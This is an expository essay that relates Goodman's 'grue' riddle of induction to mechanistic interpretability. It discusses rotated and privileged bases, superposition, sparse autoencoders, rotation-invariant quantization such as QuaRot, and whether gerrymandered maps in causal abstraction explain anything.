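# Gerrymandered predicates, rotated bases and which directions in a neural network support prediction

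## Goodman's riddle and the coordinates of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots and image classifiers, compute their outputs. Researchers typically pick out a pattern in the numbers inside a network, describe it ("this one tracks cats"), and rely on that description for inputs nobody has tried. But researchers could write the same numbers in infinitely many coordinate systems, and a pattern that looks simple in one looks complicated in another. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about colour words in 1955.

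### Grue and bleen

Goodman called his problem the new riddle of induction, where induction means inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. In the old riddle, David Hume asked why past regularities should justify any prediction at all. Goodman asked why people extend some regularities and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) illustrates his question with two generalisations. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so grammar cannot explain the difference.

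Goodman sharpened this with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. No emerald has to change colour for all emeralds to be grue. The ones examined before *t* would be green and the rest would be blue.

Suppose that, just before *t*, a gemologist has recorded thousands of emeralds, all green. A stone examined before *t* is grue exactly when it is green, so these records fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are green, the first one examined after *t* will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. Other choices of time and colour can produce any number of further generalisations that fit the same records.

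The part of Goodman's riddle that matters most for neural networks is his answer to the natural objection that "grue" is a trick word because its definition mentions a time and the definition of "green" doesn't. He added a companion word, "bleen", with the colours swapped, and showed that a speaker who starts from "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" and "blue" in the same way, by mentioning a time.

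| Word | Applies to things examined before *t* if they are | Applies to all other things if they are |
|---|---|---|
| grue | green | blue |
| bleen | blue | green |
| green | grue | bleen |
| blue | bleen | grue |

For a speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no test of syntax or meaning separates the words that are fit for induction from those that are not.

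Goodman called a predicate "projectible" if its observed instances give reason to expect it to hold of unobserved cases. A gerrymandered predicate (named after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit a result) fits the observed cases but groups things in a way that gives no such reason. These terms don't explain the difference, which Goodman attributed to entrenchment, the record of which words people have used in past predictions. Banning "grue" would not help much because anyone can build a similar word, so *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) maintains that a real solution has to work beyond that one example.

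### Layers, directions and rotations

A neural network computes in stages called layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, one for each neuron (or unit), called the input's activation vector. The layer's activation space is the space of all activation vectors it could produce. Real layers often have thousands of neurons, but three are enough to show the geometry.

A direction is an arrow of length one in activation space. To get an input's score on a direction, one takes the dot product: multiply the activation vector and the arrow entry by entry, then add up the results. A basis is a set of directions that serve as coordinate axes, here three arrows at right angles to one another. In the standard basis each axis belongs to one neuron, so the scores are just the neurons' own values. A rotation replaces these axes with others by means of an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which keeps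 all lengths and angles. (Orthogonal matrices include mirror reflections as well, and researchers loosely call both "rotations".)

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a paper about misleading experiments on network internals, contains a small rotated basis that will do as an example:

$$d_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0),\qquad d_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}(-1,1,-2),\qquad d_3=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}(-1,1,1).$$

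Suppose an input has the activation vector (3, 1, 2). Its score on $d_1$ is $(3+1)/\sqrt2$, about 2.83. Its score on $d_2$ is $(-3+1-4)/\sqrt6$, about −2.45, and its score on $d_3$ is exactly 0. The squared length is 14 in both bases (9 + 1 + 4, or 8 + 6 + 0), and the three scores determine (3, 1, 2) exactly. However, this input has three non-zero coordinates in the standard basis and only two in the rotated one. For an input with the activation vector (1, 0, 0), the rotation increases the number of non-zero coordinates from one to three. Sparsity, the property that only a few coordinates are non-zero for any one input, therefore depends on both the basis and the inputs.

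The likeness to "grue" shows best with just two directions. Suppose that an input's score on one direction, $c$, goes up with the presence of a cat, and its score on another, $r$, with the presence of a car. Rotated axes mix them:

$$p=\frac{c+r}{\sqrt2},\quad m=\frac{c-r}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad c=\frac{p+m}{\sqrt2},\quad r=\frac{p-m}{\sqrt2}.$$

The same construction works in both directions, so someone who starts from $p$ and $m$ will regard "cat" as the mixture. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use nearly this example in *Toy Models of Superposition*. To them, cat and car seem to be features, while cat plus car and cat minus car seem to be mixtures "in some important sense". They found that sense hard to define. They considered defining a feature as any function of the input, which includes the mixtures, and as any property that people can understand, which excludes any that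 a network may have learned but people have not discovered. They tentatively settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

The parallel is incomplete because a change of axes, unlike "All emeralds are grue", makes no prediction. Together, $p$ and $m$ carry exactly the same information as $c$ and $r$. Predictions about new inputs can conflict only when somebody labels an axis and applies the label to those inputs.

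The network also treats some axes differently from others. Many layers apply an activation function to each neuron separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If $c=1$ and $r=-1$, ReLU on these axes gives (1, 0). On the rotated axes the same point has $p=0$ and $m=\sqrt2$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so translating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the axes to which ReLU is applied. Interpretability researchers call a basis privileged when the architecture or the training procedure treats it differently from its rotations. Elhage and colleagues give the neurons of image networks and the inner layers of a transformer (the architecture of most language models) as examples. Their examples without a privileged basis are word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, and the transformer's residual stream, the running total to which its layers add their outputs.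 *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that a single neuron's value carries no significant information when a representation really has no privileged basis.

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the neurons, but does not guarantee it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides some evidence of this tendency. It reports that when activation functions were altered to privilege a different set of axes, the networks' activation vectors clustered around those axes instead of the standard ones.

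### A direction and its label

In this literature, the word "feature" is confusing because it can mean either the internal item that represents something or what that item represents. Philosophers of mind call the first the vehicle of the representation and the second its content. On a map, the lines are vehicles and the territory is their content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability research would gain from keeping the two apart, because asking which properties a network represents is different from asking which of its parts represent them.

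*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an online essay by a philosopher, collects examples of the word "feature" shifting between the two meanings. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an influential early study of image networks, mostly uses the word for things inside the network that weights connect to one another, but it also mentions "dog related features, including heads", which are things in the picture. The usage is still unsettled. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of internal object now called features: single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and components of a circuit.

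Here, a feature is a direction that someone takes to represent a property of the input, and its label is the concept that an interpreter says it represents. An interpreter can introduce gerrymandering by picking a bad direction, such as $p$ above, or by giving a good direction a label that is wrong in a way the inputs examined so far do not reveal. Besides a match between label and inputs, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, ask that the feature's activity predict the concept and that interventions on the feature change the related behaviour. They warn that a direction that passes these tests may still be only one of several structures in the network that represent the same concept. For instance, a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests may be only part of how the model represents refusal.

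### From neurons to directions

Early work labelled single neurons, and only some of those labels held up well. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle property that these share and found none. The images they generated to excite the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and language models have many of them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 count, also from a small language model, of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron on average. The InceptionV1 neuron is close to a real-life grue. An interpreter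 who had only animal photographs would have labelled it "cat", and every photograph would have fit that label, but the first photograph of a car would have refuted it.

The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than the activation space has dimensions. A space with *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. Because the angles are not exact, features interfere, and an input that has one feature also gets small scores on others. This does little harm if each feature is rare, since two of them seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed the trade-off in toy networks that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When most inputs contained the features, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When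 each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Most of those five directions cannot lie along a neuron's axis, so anyone looking for the features has to search among directions in general.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it because they have other possible causes. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own word. If the neuron fires only in A, the network predicts perfectly there and guesses among three words in the other situations, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Training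 therefore favours a neuron that fires in two situations, even though nothing is in superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions at arbitrary angles, and there are more of them than neurons, some procedure has to find them. Since 2023 the best-known one has been the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the first. It holds a dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, usually many more than the layer has neurons. For an activation vector $h$ its encoder computes a list of numbers $z_i$, none of them negative and most of them zero, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

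$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W h+b),\qquad \hat h=b'+\sum_i z_i d_i .$$

Each dictionary entry, with its direction and its pattern of firing, is a latent. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary so as to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, is a penalty on the sum of the latents' sizes. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents, but that number stays constant under almost every small adjustment, so it gives no useful gradient for training. The autoencoder could shrink the sum without using fewer latents, by making all the $z_i$ tiny and the arrows $d_i$ correspondingly long. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each arrow at one.

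Because the dictionary has more directions than the activation space has dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same activation vector as a weighted sum of those directions. The penalty selects among them by favoring sums with few active latents. The neurons' axes don't affect this selection, because rotating every activation vector and adjusting the encoder and dictionary to match leaves both terms of the objective unchanged.

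Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of this kind on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 most closely. They judged its latents much easier to interpret than the neurons. The latents are labeled after training, when a person or another language model reads the inputs on which a latent fires and writes down what they seem to have in common. The training objective has no term for whether these labels are correct. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether networks are really composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought it telling that similar features turned up in different models.

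### Grounds for preferring a direction

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, gives a reason to doubt that people can just keep the directions that make sense to them. Adversarial examples are inputs altered to make a network err, often by changes too slight for people to notice. In the best-known case, a classifier labelled an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In a 2019 study, classifiers trained only on adversarial images did well on ordinary photographs, so the patterns involved carry real information about new cases. Many researchers had previously blamed such errors on noise in the training data. Buckner connects the finding to Goodman's riddle by suggesting that a pattern no human would recognise might still be projectible. It might also be an artefact of the method, like a lens flare, though artefacts can help with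 prediction too.

What could justify treating some directions in activation space as features whose labels will hold for new inputs, and others as gerrymandered? Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition, and suggest that different ones may suit different purposes. In that case we would not need to find a single correct decomposition, but we would still have to decide which labels to rely on.

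One possible reason to prefer the axes $c$ and $r$ to $p$ and $m$ is sparsity. If most pictures contain a cat or a car and few contain both, $c$ and $r$ describe a typical picture with one non-zero number where $p$ and $m$ need two, and perhaps this reflects how the data came about. Another is alignment with the network's own axes, wherever the architecture privileges them. Sparsity and alignment can pick out different directions, since superposition moves features away from the neurons. The third is predictive success. A researcher fixes a direction and its label on one set of inputs, then tests them on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source and on which a grue-like label could fail.

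## What the rotation argument proves and where it stops

Rotating the axes of a layer changes nearly every number a researcher reads off it, yet the network can still produce exactly the same outputs. The proof takes one line, but it does not show that every direction is as good as any other.

### The argument

Cut a network in two at some layer. The first part, $f$, turns an input $x$ into an activation vector, and the second part, $g$, turns that vector into the output, so the whole network computes $g(f(x))$. Now take any orthogonal matrix $Q$. Its transpose $Q^\top$ (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged) undoes it, so multiplying by $Q$ and then by $Q^\top$ leaves every vector as it was. Build a second network whose first part ends with a multiplication by $Q$ and whose second part begins with a multiplication by $Q^\top$:

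$$f'(x)=Qf(x),\qquad g'(r)=g(Q^\top r),$$

$$g'(f'(x))=g(Q^\top Qf(x))=g(f(x)).$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, including inputs nobody has tried, so nobody could tell from inputs and outputs alone which network they had. But their activation vectors differ, so a direction that lies along a neuron's axis in one network generally lies between the axes in the other.

The second network may not have the same architecture as the first. If $g$ begins with a weight matrix $W$, then $g'$ begins with $WQ^\top$, which is another weight matrix, so the architecture can stay the same. If $g$ begins with ReLU, whose result depends on the axes, then $g'$ has to return to the old axes before applying ReLU, and in general no choice of weights in the original architecture can reproduce that.

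The rotation preserves lengths and angles, because both depend only on dot products and $(Qh)^\top(Qk)=h^\top k$ for any two activation vectors $h$ and $k$. It also preserves the accuracy of any linear readout of the whole vector. A linear readout, called a linear probe when it has been trained, predicts a property from a weighted sum $w^\top h$ of all the coordinates. Since $(Qw)^\top(Qh)=w^\top h$, a readout with the weights $Qw$ makes the same predictions in the rotated network. The rotation does not preserve sparsity or other properties that depend on individual coordinates, such as the accuracy of a readout limited to a few of them.

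Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, use this contrast to explain a puzzling result. They trained language models over five generations, each on text from the previous generation, and adapted a sparse autoencoder to every new generation. In the smaller model, probes regained their performance after the adaptation if they used all the latents, but not if they were limited to the best few. The information remained but had spread over more latents. A rotation of the latents would have this effect, although their derivation concerns a simplified linear autoencoder and shows only that the effect is possible.

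### A worked example at 45 degrees

Take a layer with two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and turn the axes by 45 degrees, as in the example of the cat and the car:

$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

As before, the sum and the difference of the new coordinates give back the old ones: $a=(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $b=(u-v)/\sqrt2$.

Suppose $a$ is 2 when some property is present and 0 when it is absent, and $b$ works the same way for an unrelated property. There are then four possible inputs.

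| $a$ | $b$ | $u$ | $v$ | First property present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | yes |
| 0 | 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 | yes |

Someone limited to one coordinate can detect the first property perfectly by checking whether $a$ exceeds 1. No threshold on $u$ works, because the second and third inputs have the same $u$ but need different answers. No threshold on $v$ works either, because the first and fourth inputs both have $v=0$ and also need different answers. The best threshold on either rotated coordinate gets three of the four inputs right. Using both coordinates, a threshold on $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ gets all four right.

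### Rotating a working language model

An engineer can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing the architecture. Each block reads the stream through weight matrices and writes its result back through another. The engineer multiplies the word embeddings and every writing matrix by $Q$, and the output matrix and every reading matrix by $Q^\top$. The stream then carries $Qh$ instead of $h$, and the reading matrices give each block exactly the same input as before.

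One operation stands in the way. Between blocks, many transformers apply RMSNorm, which divides the activation vector by its length (up to a constant) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor of its own. The division causes no trouble, because $Qh$ is as long as $h$:

$$\frac{Qh}{\lVert Qh\rVert}=Q\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

The learned factors act on each coordinate separately, so they would interfere with the rotation, but the engineer can merge them into the next weight matrix beforehand. *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on shrinking language models, states the result as a theorem and calls it computational invariance. It also explains how to convert networks that use LayerNorm, a related operation, so that the theorem applies to them.

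*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies this to quantization, which saves memory and time by storing numbers with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 different values. A few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest, and if the 16 values are spread widely enough to cover these outliers, almost everything else rounds to zero. QuaRot therefore rotates first, using a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all equal in size and differ only in sign. The 45-degree change of axes above is the smallest example. In 4,096 dimensions, such a matrix turns a single spike of 64 into 4,096 coordinates of size 1. The rotation is meant to destroy sparsity, and it does so about as thoroughly as any rotation can.

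A rotated version of LLAMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, kept 99% of its performance on tasks for which it had seen no examples after all its weights and activations were rounded to four bits. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most 0.47 on a standard test. These losses come from the rounding, because the rotated model computes the same function as the original before it is rounded.

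Inside the blocks, Ashkboos and colleagues could not merge every rotation into the weights. The feed-forward part of a block applies an activation function to each coordinate separately, so they rotated the coordinates after that function, while the model was running. In the attention part, an operation that encodes word positions sits between the weight matrices and the step that compares words. They therefore applied the same rotation to both sides of the comparison after that operation, which doesn't change the result because the comparison is a dot product.

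Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, so rotations that are interchangeable in exact arithmetic are no longer interchangeable once a model rounds its values. *DFRot* (2024) notes that randomised Hadamard matrices gave better results than random orthogonal ones, and that later methods train the rotation to suit the model.

The algebra doesn't explain why a few coordinates of the residual stream stand out when the stream works equally well in any rotation. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Guda points to a 2023 study by Elhage and colleagues that traced most of the effect to Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting a network's weights during training. Adam rescales the adjustments separately for each coordinate, so training can favour the stored axes even where the finished function does not depend on them. In the residual stream, alignment with an axis is therefore weak evidence that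 a direction is meaningful. QuaRot removes the outliers from the coordinates without changing the outputs.

The rotation turns the weights along with the activation vectors, so directions in the residual stream can still differ in how they relate to both. For example, the row of the output matrix that determines the score of the word "Paris" defines a direction. The rotation turns this direction and every activation vector by the same $Q$, so the angles between them don't change. Guda measured such angles in a range of language models and found that the direction of the word a model was about to predict lay roughly 84 to 87 degrees from the directions along which the model's activation vectors varied most. These angles would be the same in every rotated copy of the models. The rotation argument therefore rules out preferring a direction because of its coordinates alone, but we can still prefer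 one because of its relation to the data or the weights.

The rotation preserves the model's output only if the later weights are adjusted to compensate. In another experiment, Guda applied a random rotation within a few high-variance directions of the stream and did not adjust the later weights. The first word fragment of the model's continuation changed in 64% of cases. When Guda did the same within a random 12-dimensional subspace, the text stayed the same for about 23 fragments on average.

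### Where the likeness to grue ends

A change of axes makes no prediction about new inputs, so it cannot produce a conflict like the one between "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". It corresponds to a change of vocabulary, which is harmless in Goodman's riddle too. A speaker of the grue language can state that all emeralds are green by saying that they are grue if someone examines them before *t* and bleen otherwise. Speakers of the two languages begin to disagree when each extends a simple word from their own language to unexamined stones. In a neural network, the corresponding step is to pick a direction, label it and apply the label to new inputs.

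Suppose that $a$ is 1 when a picture shows a wolf and 0 otherwise, that $b$ is 1 when it shows snow and 0 otherwise, and that every picture in the sample shows both or neither. An interpreter looking for a "wolf" direction might choose (1, 0), whose score is $a$, or (0, 1), whose score is $b$. The two scores are equal on every picture in the sample. But a picture of a wolf in a meadow without snow has $a=1$ and $b=0$, so the first direction gives a score of 1 and the second gives 0.

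Many directions besides these two sort the sample perfectly. A direction at an angle $\theta$ from the $a$ axis has the entries $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, so every sampled wolf scores $\cos\theta+\sin\theta$ on it and every other sampled picture scores 0. The direction sorts the sample perfectly whenever the wolves' score is positive, which is true for any angle between −45 and 135 degrees. Suppose the interpreter counts a new picture as a wolf if it scores more than half of what the sampled wolves scored. The wolf in the meadow scores $\cos\theta$, which is more than half the sampled wolves' score exactly when $\cos\theta>\sin\theta$. Directions in this range therefore classify it as a wolf if they are below 45 degrees, but not if they are above. At 45 degrees, the direction of $u$, its score is exactly half.

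A better choice of basis would not have prevented this. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are axes of the standard basis, so the interpreter cannot choose between them by checking alignment with the network's axes. Sparsity favours $u$ and $v$ here, because every sampled wolf has two non-zero coordinates in the old basis and only one in the new. But $u$ is the one direction that yields no prediction for the new picture. With more varied data, sparsity can single out the right basis. The interpreter needs a picture that shows a wolf without snow or snow without a wolf.

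This uncertainty has a different source from the freedom to rotate. In the coordinates $u$ and $v$, the direction (1, 0) becomes (0.71, 0.71), but it is still the same readout and gives the same score on every possible picture. The directions for wolf and snow are different readouts that happen to agree on the sample, so an interpreter who fixed the axes would still have to choose between them.

### Maps that stretch and bend

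The one-line proof requires only that $Q$ be invertible, so it also works for any invertible matrix $M$, with $M^{-1}$ in place of $Q^\top$. Linear readouts of the whole vector still work after their weights are adjusted, but lengths and angles can change. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but multiplying the first coordinate by ten gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are about 11 degrees apart. A claim that two features are nearly perpendicular therefore depends on treating some sets of coordinates as better than others. RMSNorm gives some support for doing so in the residual stream, because it divides by length, which stretching changes.

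The map can also be nonlinear. Replacing $(a,b)$ with $(a,\,b+a^2)$ loses no information, because subtracting $a^2$ from the second coordinate recovers $b$. But $b$ is now a nonlinear function of the coordinates, and $b+a^2$, which used to be nonlinear, has its own axis. With enough freedom to choose such maps, an interpreter can give almost any property its own axis, and saying that a network represents something as a direction then means little.

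This matters in practice because researchers do search for suitable maps. In the approach called causal abstraction, they start with a hypothesis about which algorithm a network carries out and test it by intervening on the network. Take a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, whom the model has to name. A simple algorithm might first record the order in which the names appear and then use this record to pick the answer, Juana. To test whether the network does the same, researchers

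1. run it on one sentence and on a second one with a different order of names,
2. apply a map $\varphi$ to both activation vectors,
3. copy the coordinates that are supposed to hold the record from the second vector into the first,
4. undo the map and let the network finish.

They then check whether the answer matches the one the algorithm would give after the same swap. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of matches over many pairs. In the original form of this search, the map is a rotation, which the researchers train to maximize this accuracy.

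Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions, there are maps, one for each layer, under which the network matches the algorithm perfectly. The conditions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
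- Different inputs always produce different activation vectors, in every layer.
- From every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output, without ties.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron in a suitable layer, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The last condition restricts "any algorithm" to algorithms that solve the same task as the network. The theorem still covers every way of getting the same answers, and an interpreter wants to tell these apart.

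The proof builds a lookup table. Inputs can produce only countably many activation vectors, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so a map can give every vector its own number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input, which determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. Swapping coordinates between two inputs creates a combination that no input produces. The map can send each such combination back to any unused activation vector, and the proof picks one that makes the network give the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

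Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be found in practice, which the proof that they exist does not establish. They trained reversible neural networks to act as maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. On the task with the two names, the maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random weights. These results go beyond the theorem, since a random network does not solve the task. The largest model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfectly accurate from the start of training. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

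### Restricting the maps

An obvious reply is to allow only rotations, or only linear maps, and one of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this. They trained small networks on a logical task that two algorithms solve. The first computes "(A and B) or (B and C)" and the second computes the equivalent "B and (A or C)", where each letter stands for whether two input vectors are equal. By intervening during training, they made a network rely on the first algorithm, so they knew in advance which one the map should identify. When the map was a rotation, accuracy was perfect for the first algorithm and about 75% for the second, but the difference almost vanished when the map was non-linear. The same thing happened in a network trained to rely on the second algorithm.

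Rotations thus found the right answer in a case where it was known, but training had placed the algorithm's variables along the network's own axes, which made the test about as favourable to rotations as possible. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust linear maps but acknowledge that they cannot formally justify this preference. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a rotation can supply some of the answer itself rather than find it in the network.

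*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead by linking features that have no causal connection in the network, so that together they behave like the variable the researcher was looking for. In one of its tasks, a linear map more flexible than a rotation made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations carried less risk of this but failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps. Limiting the class of maps therefore makes one kind of error less likely and another more likely. It would not have helped in the wolf example either, because both directions there were linear.

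Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They are willing to grant that a network implements every algorithm that some invertible map can match to it, even though the maps look "rather gerrymandered", but they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour.

In their example task, someone sees two pairs of pictures, such as two shapes and two faces, and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The natural algorithm records whether the shapes match, records whether the faces match, and compares the two records. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit, which records whether the shapes match and then computes the final answer from all four pictures. This circuit has no separate record of whether the faces match, but we can define one from the first record and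 the final answer, because the faces match exactly when those two agree.

The definition has the same form as "grue". If everything is either green or blue, a thing is grue exactly when "green" and "examined before *t*" are both true of it or both false. As in Goodman's case, one can translate in either direction without loss. The two circuits respond alike to matching interventions, but the interventions are not equally simple. Changing the record for the shapes requires setting a single variable in the first circuit, while in the second it requires setting a variable and replacing the rule that produces the final answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions does not show where in a network each variable is represented.

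Geiger and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they predict what a system will do in new circumstances. If a child uses the natural algorithm to solve the task with shapes and faces, she should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A map that amounts to a lookup table gives no reason to expect this.

They add that the maps in the theorem are very hard to find, and that reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the same task, the one that stores a copy of the first picture. Its accuracy stayed near 50%, apparently because the reversible network was too small to learn such a complicated function. For the other two algorithms, reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps in every layer, so difficulty alone doesn't rule out gerrymandered maps.

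The appeal to prediction does better. In the main experiment on the two names, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, they could no longer align the random network, even with complex maps. The trained network still aligned perfectly under a non-linear map and fairly well under a rotation. The perfect score on random networks had apparently depended on testing the map on names from its training data. In this experiment, prediction separated a network that had learned the task from one that had not, without any limit on the maps.

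It did not do so in the logical task. The test inputs there were also new (fresh random vectors), but the non-linear map still fitted the wrong algorithm almost as well as the right one. The vectors came from the same source as the training data, so testing on them would not have exposed a map that worked only on data from that source, just as more pictures of wolves in snow would not have helped the interpreter. Geiger and colleagues expect an explanation to carry over to new cases when it uses parts that are "native to how the system works". They don't offer a test for which parts are native, and they think the right limits on maps may differ between kinds of systems and between tasks.

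## What philosophers have proposed to separate good predicates from bad ones

Geiger and colleagues left open how to tell which parts of a system are native to it. Philosophers have worked on a similar question about predicates since 1955. Their proposals are about words, properties and concepts, so they need some adapting before anyone can apply them to directions in a network.

Take the cat and car directions again, with scores $c$ and $r$, and the mixed direction, with score $p=(c+r)/\sqrt2$. Suppose an interpreter has only photographs of animals, so that $r$ is 0 in all of them. Then $p$ equals $c/\sqrt2$, and a suitable threshold on either $c$ or $p$ picks out exactly the photographs of cats, so the interpreter could label either direction "cat". The choice matters for a photograph of a car, which scores 0 on the cat direction but well above 0 on the mixed one.

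### Entrenchment

Goodman's answer was entrenchment, a predicate's record of use in past predictions. When two generalisations fit the same observations but conflict over new cases, he keeps the one whose predicates are much better entrenched. "Green" has a long record of use and "grue" has none, so the gemologist should expect new emeralds to be green.

The rule is useful for choosing labels, since it favours "cat" over "cat if photographed before 2030, otherwise car". But the interpreter with the animal photographs could label either direction "cat", and the word is equally entrenched in both cases. The directions themselves have no record of past use, because they did not exist before someone trained the network. If the interpreter learns from photographs of cars that the mixed direction also responds to cars, its accurate label becomes "cat or car", which is less entrenched. By then,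 however, the photographs have already distinguished the two directions. Entrenched words may be more helpful for comparing whole bases, by counting how many directions in each match a list of familiar concepts.

Luigi Scorzato objects in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that entrenchment is too conservative. An old theory patched with many ad hoc corrections would be better entrenched than a new theory that is simple and accurate. He also doubts that anyone can count past uses, since a person can repeat a home experiment thousands of times a day, while an experiment at the physics laboratory CERN may take twenty years to prepare. Goodman had partly answered the charge of conservatism by allowing a new predicate to inherit entrenchment from a family of older ones. A word for a new breed of cat would start with some entrenchment, but a word for a pattern in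 a neural network that resembles nothing people have named would not.

### Similarity and natural properties

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), the American philosopher W. V. Quine tried to explain why people's habits of prediction work as well as they do. He observed that two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones would be if only one of the grue ones were green. People are born with a sense of such likenesses, and Quine argued that natural selection has made it fairly reliable, because creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before reproducing.

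Interpreters rely on this sense when they look for what the highest-scoring images for a direction have in common. When the sample includes photographs of cars, the top images for the cat direction look alike, while those for the mixed direction look like a jumble.

But natural selection favors survival, which does not always require accurate beliefs. As the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie pointed out, a hiker is better off mistaking a boulder for a bear than the reverse. Quine's account allows for this, because he expected science to correct our inborn sense of similarity and eventually replace it. For example, dolphins look like fish, but biologists group them with mammals.

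In a network, the dot product of two activation vectors can replace the way things look, as a rough measure of how similarly the network treats two inputs. Rotations preserve dot products, but the distribution of the data can still make them favour one direction. In the animal photographs, every cat's activation vector points exactly along the cat direction, which is a reason to prefer that direction to the mixed one. The same reasoning fails in the sample where every wolf stood in snow, because the activation vectors there point along the direction halfway between wolf and snow, which left a wolf in a meadow unclassified.

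David Lewis, another American philosopher, thought that the difference between good and bad predicates lies in the world. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) he allowed that any collection of things, however arbitrary, has a corresponding property. Only a few of these properties are perfectly natural, and they account for real resemblances and causal powers. Other properties are less natural the more complicated a definition they need in terms of the perfectly natural ones. On this view "green" is more natural than "grue", whichever words a speaker starts with. Lewis expressly rejected the idea that human psychology could make a property natural.

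His ranking applies to what a label means, and it places "cat" above most gerrymandered alternatives. It does not help an interpreter decide whether a direction tracks wolves or snow, because both are respectable kinds of thing.

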